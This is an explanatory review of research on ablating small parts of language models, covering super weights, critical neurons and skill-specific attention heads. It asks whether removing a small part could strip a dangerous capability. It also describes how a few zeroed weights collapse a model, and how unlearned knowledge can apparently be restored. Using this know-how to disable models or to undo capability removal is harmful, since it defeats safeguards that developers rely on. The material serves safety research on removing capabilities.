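# Small parts of neural networks whose removal disables a whole capability

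## What it means for a small part to carry a capability

A neural network combines an input with a large set of numbers, called weights, according to fixed rules. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the trained weights can then perform an ablation, which means disabling part of the network, usually by setting its weights or output to zero, and measuring what the network can still do. Ablation often changes little. In some networks, though, removing a few weights or a handful of larger units causes the loss of one capability, or of nearly all capabilities at once (a collapse). A capability here is the ability to do one kind of task, such as arithmetic or writing code, measured by a score on test problems.

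This matters for AI safety because, if a dangerous skill depended on a small, known part of a model, someone could remove the skill by removing that part. A part that can be used this way is a hook. Whether real models have hooks, and whether people who want the skill back could restore it after the hook is removed, are empirical questions. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 72 billion weights, and from smaller models that researchers trained for these experiments.

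### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

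Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. If the text is about Mary handing something to John, a head can carry information about John forward to where the model has to supply a name. The MLP block works at each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at its position, and outputs that number times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

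What ties the heads and blocks together is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat it as a shared channel: the token's own vector goes in first, and every head and block takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. If x is the vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving it is

x + (outputs of the layer's heads) + (output of its MLP block).

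Because each layer only adds its output to a running total, a head in layer 3 can affect layer 20 directly. Disabling a part removes one term from that total. The rest of the network still runs, but every later part receives a total that may be unlike any that occurred during training.

"Small part" can mean units of very different sizes. The models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have 2 to 4 billion weights. Each has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so one MLP block is a substantial piece of the model, while a single neuron is a tiny fraction of it.

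### Features and shared neurons

Researchers often describe the activity at one position as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in that activity that represents something, such as the text being in French. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked mainly with the third, under which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular.

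If a network has more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives from the pigeonhole principle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network can still store and recover them, using the smallest possible case, with two features and one number to hold them. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. A 1 means the first is on, and a −1 means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because the stored number is then 0 and both appear to be off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so two features that are each on for one input in a hundred are both on for one in ten thousand.

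This arrangement is called superposition, and it helps when features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference because the directions overlap, so activity along one looks like weak activity along others.

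Removing a shared neuron harms everything that uses it, which makes it hard to cut out a single capability. Sharing also complicates measurement. In the two-feature example, Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a simple nonlinear readout recovers them almost perfectly. A weak linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a feature is gone from the network.

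Researchers disagree about how much neurons in real language models are shared between features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restate the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features depending on context. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples of mixed neurons in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) sampled what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the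 Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle shared activity.

Clean neurons, which each have one clear job, would make selective removal easier, but the part to remove could still be large because a capability can draw on thousands of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only a few of its many parallel blocks for each token), and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in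 the largest. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Ways to disable a part

The simplest ablation replaces a part's output with zero. Testing every attention head one at a time takes L × H evaluations for a model with L layers and H heads per layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the use of this method on heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed very little.

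However, zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a head's output is about 10 on every input, give or take 1. Training has fitted the later layers to that 10. Zeroing the head removes both the constant 10 and the variation around it, though only the variation carries information about the input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some body of text, which keeps the 10 and removes only the variation. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

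Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the part supplied. Spoofing occurs when the new value acts as false information, or clashes with what other parts supply, and makes later activity incoherent. To isolate deletion, they replaced the part's output with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, using sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. For the median head or MLP block, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero, so nearly nine tenths of the part's apparent importance under zeroing came from using zero as the replacement. The best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 18% as much as a resampled value.

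The gap between zeroing neurons and setting them to their mean isn't always that large. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled a random half of the neurons inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy at guessing the next token fell from 60% to 48% when those neurons were set to zero and to 50% when they were set to their mean, but to between 18% and 27% when they were given resampled values. Most of those neurons have activations centred on zero, so their mean is close to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports the opposite order in image networks, where zeroing did significantly less damage than inserting the mean.

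When a part's output is replaced with zero, most of the damage may come from zero being a bad constant. If so, someone who receives the model with the part zeroed can repair most of it by fitting a better constant, without retraining anything else. A large drop under zero ablation alone therefore shows only that the model needs the part in the sense that complete removal hurts performance. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which relies on zeroing heads, interprets its own large drops this way.

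### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

A part is necessary for a capability if the score falls when someone disables it. Disabling any large enough set of parts will lower the score, so the comparison needs a matched control: an ablation of equally many parts of the same kind, chosen at random from the rest of the network. Li and Subramani define

necessity = (accuracy under the control − accuracy under the ablation) ÷ original accuracy.

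A part is sufficient for a capability if it can produce that capability with everything else disabled. This is a much stronger property than being necessary, and small parts seldom have it. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found attention heads that models need for particular skills, but the models performed poorly with those heads intact and most of the others disabled. Removing a part can disable a capability even if the part isn't sufficient for it. Similarly, disconnecting a spark plug lead can stop a small engine, though the lead can't do the engine's work by itself.

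A hook must be selective, which means that disabling it harms the target capability and spares the others. Bair and colleagues build this into their definition of a task-specific head, and contrast these heads with "universal" ones, whose removal damages many skills at once. A part can easily be necessary for a capability without being selective for it. Li and Subramani used two automatic methods to find the parts that matter most for each of six tasks, then measured how much more performance on a task fell when they disabled its own parts than when they disabled another task's. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method. For individual neurons, it was 27 to 29 points.

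Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example of a task also mattered on at least half of the examples, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Disabling the small group of recurring neurons still hurt the task badly in most cases, so the task does depend on them, but a capability may also depend on neurons that matter on only some examples.

### An invented example

Suppose a model scores 80 on arithmetic and 70 on a set of other tasks. The other tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25. In arithmetic the model has to produce the answer, so guessing scores about 0. The model has three parts of equal size, A, B and C, any of which might carry its arithmetic capability.

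| Part removed | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 |
| A | 5 | 69 |
| B | 2 | 26 |
| C | 40 | 69 |
| Random part of the same size | 78 | 69 |

Removing B causes collapse, meaning the model can no longer do much of anything, including arithmetic. Calling B "the arithmetic part" would be like calling the power cable the arithmetic part of a calculator. B has the highest necessity score, (78 − 2) ÷ 80 = 0.95, against 0.91 for A and 0.48 for C, but removing it also lowers the score on the other tasks to 26, one point above guessing.

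Removing C affects the other tasks as little as removing A does, but it leaves half of the arithmetic score. C may handle only some kinds of problem, or other parts may do the same work. Later layers may also offset the loss within the same computation, which researchers call self-repair. Whatever the reason, C is selective but incomplete, and only A is both selective and complete, or very nearly complete.

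### Storing a capability and controlling its use

Even A's scores don't show what A does. A might hold the procedure for adding and multiplying, or it might detect that the text calls for arithmetic and trigger a procedure stored in thousands of weights elsewhere. The table would look the same either way. To get arithmetic back, the model would have to relearn the procedure if A held it, but would need only a new trigger if the procedure is elsewhere. A little training, or a signal inserted by hand, might provide that trigger.

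There is good reason to take the second possibility seriously. Bair and colleagues describe the heads they studied as executing capabilities rather than storing facts. Work on unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge, gives clearer reason for caution. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that one such method mostly works by adding a lot of junk to the residual stream when a prompt touches on hazardous material. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again on those prompts and restored a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. These methods alter weights instead of cutting out parts, so the results don't carry over directly to ablation, but they show that a model can score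 low on a test and still have much of the knowledge being tested.

### Four demands on a hook

A hook worth relying on has to meet four demands, and the invented figures for A speak only to the first two.

1. Removing the hook removes the capability fully. A score of 40 out of 80 may still be enough to do harm, and the loss has to hold across different tests of the skill and different ways of asking.
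2. Removing it spares the rest of the model. This may be impossible for some skills: Anthropic, which has experimented with training networks so that a capability sits in a removable part, warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.
3. It still works after the model has changed. Developers and users train models further for their own purposes, and a part that carried arithmetic before that training may not carry it afterwards.
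4. The capability does not return cheaply once the hook is out. Almost any skill will come back with enough training, so the useful yardstick is what it would cost to teach the same skill to a similar model that never had it. If A only controlled the use of arithmetic, the cost of getting it back could be a tiny fraction of that.

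## Deleting a few weights or neurons can break the whole model

Deleting a single weight can break some language models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. The model went from producing sensible completions to producing gibberish. They call a weight like this a super weight.

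They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a probability of 20%. They also averaged the model's accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
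|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation put back | 50.1% | 721 |

Most of the questions are multiple choice with a few options, so 35% is close to guessing. On the one set where the model has to supply a missing word, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The 7,000 weights in the third row are the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some are larger than it. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical.

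### How one weight can matter so much

Super weights sit in the down projection, usually in an early layer. The down projection is the last weight matrix in an MLP block. It holds the fixed vectors that the block's neurons output, and each number in such a vector sets how strongly one neuron writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The super weight of Llama-7B connects neuron 7003 in layer 2 to coordinate 3968. Yu and colleagues traced its effect forward:

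1. At one position in the text, the neuron has a far larger activation than the neurons around it.
2. The super weight, which is also unusually large, multiplies that activation. Coordinate 3968 normally receives the sum of some 11,000 small contributions, one per neuron, but here a single product swamps the rest.
3. The result goes into the residual stream, where the huge value persists at the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt.
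4. Training has fitted those layers to a residual stream that contains this value. When it shrinks, their outputs go wrong.

Invented numbers can illustrate the scale of step 2. If 11,000 ordinary products are each about 0.001 in size and have random signs, their sum is roughly 0.1 in size. Multiplying a single activation of 200 by a weight of 2 adds 400.

Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already described these huge values, which can be 100,000 times larger than other activations. They found that the values stay largely constant whatever the input and act as bias terms, which are fixed numbers added to the model's calculations, and that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry these values. Yu and colleagues traced the massive activation to the super weight, finding that zeroing this weight cut the activation by 75%.

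The last row of the table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues set the super weight to zero but restored the massive activation by hand in the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity stayed more than a hundred times too high, so the weight must do more than produce the massive activation. The model applies the weight at every position in the text, including those where no massive activation arises, and that may account for the rest of the damage.

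The damaged model assigns more probability to very common tokens. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

A later study, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, describes how some layers greatly enlarge a token's vector and another layer then abruptly shrinks it. This would help explain why later searches found critical parts near the end of the network as well as near the beginning.

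Finding a super weight takes a single prompt. Yu and colleagues looked for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. They then zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the spikes subsided. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. In the chat versions they checked, the super weights were at the same coordinates as in the base models.

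### Critical neurons in 21 models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for neurons instead of single weights, in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Their search has two stages. In the first, they feed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and record every neuron's activation, then add random noise to the input vectors and record the activations again. They do this 100 times, and score each neuron s by how much it moves:

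importance(s) = average of |activation without noise − activation with noise|.

In the second stage, they mask the top-ranked neuron (set its activation to zero), then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold. The search is greedy, so they don't go back to check whether a smaller or different set would have been enough.

It stopped after between 3 and 45 neurons. These are some of the results, with perplexity measured on a larger body of Wikipedia text:

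| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model that gave each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The masked Llama-3.3-70B is much worse than that, which means it puts its confidence in wrong tokens. Qwen2.5-32B is a different case. A perplexity of 101 is serious damage, but when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one, their search found no sufficient set within 1,000 neurons. The claim that all 21 models collapse therefore leans on a lenient threshold. (In their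 abstract they also attach a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72B model. In the results that rise belongs to Gemma-7B, and the 72B model's is a little over three orders.)

After masking, three of the largest models scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science to code. Guessing would have scored higher on the multiple-choice tests, but the scoring needs a readable answer, and these models printed strings of backslashes or garbled characters. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer answer, not that they had lost the knowledge.

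#### The third neuron

They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has three critical neurons, "What is the capital of France?" With the first neuron masked, "Paris" was still the model's top prediction, with a probability of 74%. Masking two lowered the probability to 46%, still the highest. Masking all three lowered it to 0.0005%, and "Paris" fell to 30,698th place.

To check whether a single neuron was responsible, Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. With none masked, perplexity is 17.9. Masking any one neuron leaves it below 18.5, any two below 19.7 and any three below 24.9, but masking all four raises it to 1.59 million. Llama-3.2-3B behaves similarly, although one combination of three does more damage than the others. So in the 1B model, any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent this collapse, and someone who tested them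 one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the outputs of all seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing their sign raised it to 26, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Whether the outputs are large seems to matter much more than their sign. This may be because transformers rescale the vector at each position before each block reads it, so one huge coordinate of either sign keeps all the others small. Qin and colleagues tried removing the rescaling step from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, and the model still collapsed, but this doesn't settle the matter because the other 15 layers kept theirs.

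The same neurons were also critical in related models. Masking the three neurons identified in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised the base model's perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351, so the model already depended on them before instruction tuning.

#### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues describe their 72B model as having over 1.1 billion neurons, but they don't explain this total, and it is hard to make sense of. Their stated proportions imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, whose MLP blocks contain only 458,752 (32 × 14,336). *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting a row or column of every attention and MLP projection as a neuron, but its total for the equally large Llama-3.1-8B is still only 1,245,184. Even if Qin and colleagues counted each neuron once for every token in their passage, their proportions would still imply about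 7.5 million neurons per token in Llama-3-8B.

The proportion of neurons masked depends on how researchers count the model's total neurons, but the number masked does not. Five neurons in Llama-3-8B are about 2 in 100 million by Qin and colleagues' count and 4 in a million by Ji and colleagues'.

Most of the critical neurons are in the down projection, where a "neuron" appears to be one coordinate of the MLP block's entire output rather than a neuron in the usual sense. Masking it discards what thousands of ordinary neurons add to that coordinate, including anything a super weight contributes. So it is quite likely that Yu and colleagues often removed the same massive activations as Qin and colleagues by a different method, though nobody has compared the coordinates.

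### Do all models have such a weak point?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the super-weight experiment at Amazon. They first zeroed coordinates that they credit to Yu and colleagues, in five models, and all five collapsed. Mistral-7B went from a perplexity of 8 to one too large to represent, and from 80.3% to 25.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options. OLMo-1B went from 13 to 47,951. (The 2024 directory of super weights has entries for four of the five. It has none for Meta-Llama-3-8B.)

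They had no coordinates for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections, which had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon "does not universally apply" to modern language models, at least when the weights are chosen by size.

That last qualification is doing most of the work. Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor guide, by removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B almost for free. And in four of the five unaffected models, or close variants of them, other searches did find a small set of neurons whose removal breaks the model:

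| Model | Perplexity after zeroing the two largest weights | Perplexity in other searches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 17.7 → 1.58 million, 4 neurons (Qin and colleagues, Instruct version) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 13.4 → 379,000, 4 neurons (Qin and colleagues, Instruct version) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 → 12.21 | 12.4 → 401, 11 neurons (Qin and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 → 8.92 | 13.6 → 879, 90 neurons (Ji and colleagues) |
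| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.08 → 24.04 | none |

The null results are therefore stronger evidence about the search than about the models. They are still consistent with a narrower claim, that in some models no single weight is critical. If any one of four neurons can keep Llama-3.2-1B working, zeroing one or two weights might have no effect, however well they were chosen.

Some direct evidence for that narrower claim comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose parallel blocks are called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on a company's research blog, Wesel (2025) applied the spike-based search to four of these models. All four had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the weights behind them. Its three super weights lie in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified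 as critical. Wesel suggests that most such models spread the work more evenly because their training penalises overuse of any one expert. Wesel acknowledges that this is a guess, and testing it would take expensive training runs.

The replications also show that a "collapsed" model can keep at least some of its knowledge even when it can no longer write a sentence. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights raises its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but the model still scores 60.5% on ARC-Easy, down from 73.3%. Subramanian and colleagues scored that test by checking which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, so it never had to write anything. Wesel saw a similar result with Qwen3-MoE, which produced nonsense in conversation but still beat guessing on a knowledge test scored by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

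### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that stay active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual problems, and recorded how strongly each neuron activated as the model wrote its answers. They kept only neurons that ranked near the top within their block on all four prompts, then zeroed a growing share of them until the model failed. They call the resulting sets keystone neurons.

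Ji and colleagues found larger sets than Qin and colleagues did, ranging from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. In the representative results, which cover models from three families and the mixture-of-experts model, masking these sets reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Masking the same number of random neurons usually had little effect, but Qwen3-8B dropped from 94% to 64% on a mathematics test after losing 126 random neurons. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with entirely different prompts of the same four kinds, the sets overlapped by 74% to 97%.

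Qwen3-8B also shows the reverse of OLMo-7B's pattern. With its keystone neurons turned off, it scores zero on every benchmark, but its perplexity on web text rises only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it still predicts text about as well as a somewhat weaker model. Its inability to answer questions is therefore not a general loss of language, and a perplexity test alone would have missed the failure.

Ji and colleagues fixed each keystone neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its average value over a response, and then at its value at the first generated token. Every score was still zero both times, which suggests that these neurons don't act as the constants that Sun and colleagues described. Moderately rescaling the keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models also caused steep losses, whereas Llama-3.3-70B tolerated having its critical neurons scaled by half. So small sets of parts are probably indispensable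 for more than one reason, with some supplying a large, nearly constant value and others carrying a signal that changes from token to token.

### Training only the critical parts

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only these important weights is an efficient way to change a model. They used OLMo-1B, which scored 60.7% on ARC-Easy before this training. Training between 100 and 8,192 "super weights", with everything else frozen, lowered its accuracy to about 25%, which is chance. Including the neighbouring entries in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, and LoRA, a standard method that makes a small coordinated change to a whole matrix, raised it to 68.8%.

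Their explanation is that each trained weight moves on its own while the rest of its row and column stays fixed, which breaks relationships the model depends on. The random-weight comparison supports this, although that comparison rests on a single run. However, nearly all of these "super weights" must be ordinary large weights, because the methods section describes selecting them by size and no model is known to have thousands of super weights. The result is therefore better evidence about training a model's largest weights than about training its critical ones.

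Ji and colleagues got the opposite result with keystone neurons. Training only these neurons on mathematics problems raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on a set of school-level problems from 29.3% to 50.3%, compared with 45.0% when the whole model was trained. In the 8B model the gain was under one point, and it looks good mainly because training the whole model made the score much worse. Training keystone neurons may work when training scattered weights doesn't because each neuron is a full row or column of a matrix, with thousands of weights that can change together.

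### Models that also process images

Vision-language models join an image-processing network to a language model, so researchers can use them to test where the fragile parts are. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked two such models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object, and masked neurons until the models could no longer describe the pictures properly.

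Collapsing LLaVA-1.5-7b required masking four neurons, which were the same for every kind of object. All four were in down projections, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. InstructBLIP required masking between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object, with trains requiring by far the most. Masking the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on either model. Once a model had collapsed, it also failed on plain text.

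InstructBLIP may not be more robust, although Lu and colleagues interpret the difference that way. Its language component, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which can be wrecked by zeroing a single weight, and fine-tuning left super weights in place in the models that Yu and colleagues checked. Lu and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone in LLaVA but by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP. A poor ranking would produce a count in the thousands even if a handful of neurons were enough, and they acknowledge that their sets may not be minimal. Zeroing Llama-7B's known super weight in InstructBLIP would be an easy way to test whether InstructBLIP is just as fragile.

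### Why these parts can't limit one capability

In these experiments, every part whose removal collapses a model is like part B in the invented example, the power cable. Scores on benchmarks of code, mathematics, science, languages and factual recall all fall together. Masking less doesn't make the effect more selective, at least for critical neurons. With three of the four masked, Llama-3.2-1B still predicts text nearly as well as before, and with the fourth masked too, it can't do anything. Parts like these could at most be used to disable a whole model.

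The searches were also bound to find general-purpose parts. Ji and colleagues discarded any neuron that wasn't active on all four kinds of task, and Qin and colleagues stopped when the model could no longer predict an ordinary passage of text. Neither method would detect a part that only matters for writing code. Finding such a part requires comparing tasks, as Bair and colleagues did to separate task-specific attention heads from universal ones.

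Lu and colleagues did find one small set of parts with a selective effect. InstructBLIP passes image information to its language model through a connecting module called the Q-Former. Masking 30 to 150 of the module's 9,216 neurons, or at most 1.6%, was enough to make the descriptions stop matching the images, while perplexity only rose two- or threefold. But the designers built the Q-Former as the only route from image to text, and an ordinary language model has no comparable module that all its knowledge of chemistry, for example, must pass through.

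## Deleting a few heads or weights can remove one skill

Anyone looking for a part that matters to only one skill has to score skills separately, because an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Researchers studying image-recognition networks ran into this problem in 2018. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* rates each unit of a network by how selectively it responds to one class of image:

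selectivity = (a − b) ÷ (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and b is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Highly selective units turned out to matter no more than others for overall performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they mattered somewhat less (the rank correlation was −0.43).

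In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy changed so little because a 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

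Recognising bedrooms is a much narrower ability than solving maths problems or writing code. Do these broader skills also depend on a few parts of a language model?

### Finding the heads

Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter to one skill in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The obvious method is greedy search, which disables each head in turn, keeps the one whose removal hurts the skill most disabled, and repeats. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five of them this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations of the model.

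Their alternative is to switch off random groups of heads and then work out which heads caused the damage. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 groups, each containing about 2% of the heads, and scored the model on 100 problems with each group switched off. Each run therefore disables about 20 heads, and each head is off in only about two of the 100 runs.

Let yᵢ be the model's score in run i, and let Φᵢⱼ be 1 if head j is off in that run and 0 otherwise. They assume that

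y = β₀ + Φx + ε,

where β₀ is the score with every head working, xⱼ is the change in score from losing head j, and ε is noise. With M runs, they choose the β₀ and x that minimise

(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ Σ|xⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the observed scores. The second penalizes every nonzero effect, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This is a lasso regression. The five heads with the most negative x are the ones to remove.

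With 100 scores and 1,024 unknown effects, ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. If k of the N heads matter, the number of runs needed grows like k log(N/k), a result from compressed sensing, the theory behind the method. For five heads out of 1,024, that is a constant times about 27. The second is additivity, meaning that removing several heads does about as much damage as the sum of removing each alone, so interactions between heads can be treated as noise. Additivity fails for the four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B, where losing any three does little and losing all four destroys the model. This method would miss a group of heads like that, because a random 2% of the heads would almost never include all four.

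On the main maths test, removing the heads found with 100 runs lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the heads found by the full greedy search, which takes 5,120 runs. The faster method took more than 100 runs in total, because Bair and colleagues tried several numbers and sizes of groups for each task and kept the combination that found the heads whose removal did the most damage. Testing every setting in the grid they recommend as a starting point would take 1,800 runs.

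### How much of the skill is left

The next table shows scores before and after removing the five heads, averaged over three repeats of the search. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. "Lost elsewhere" is the average loss, in points, on four general tests of common sense, reading and knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | Lost elsewhere | MBPP | Lost elsewhere |
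|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 1.0 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 1.0 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 0.2 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 1.0 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 0.7 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 1.8 |

Zeroing the chosen heads' outputs lowers the GSM8K score by 40.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers it by only about 6 points. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs in Llama-3.1-8B with their mean lowers the score by 36.3 points, nearly as much as zeroing them, so most of the drop isn't caused by using zero as the replacement value.

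However, Llama-3.1-8B without its five heads still solves nearly half of the problems it could solve before. These heads are therefore more like part C of the invented example than part A, because removing them has a selective but incomplete effect. Removing just two of them, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowers the score by 35 points, which is most of the drop. Bair and colleagues note that earlier research on arithmetic had already identified both heads. One mostly attends to the first number in a sum, and the other to the second.

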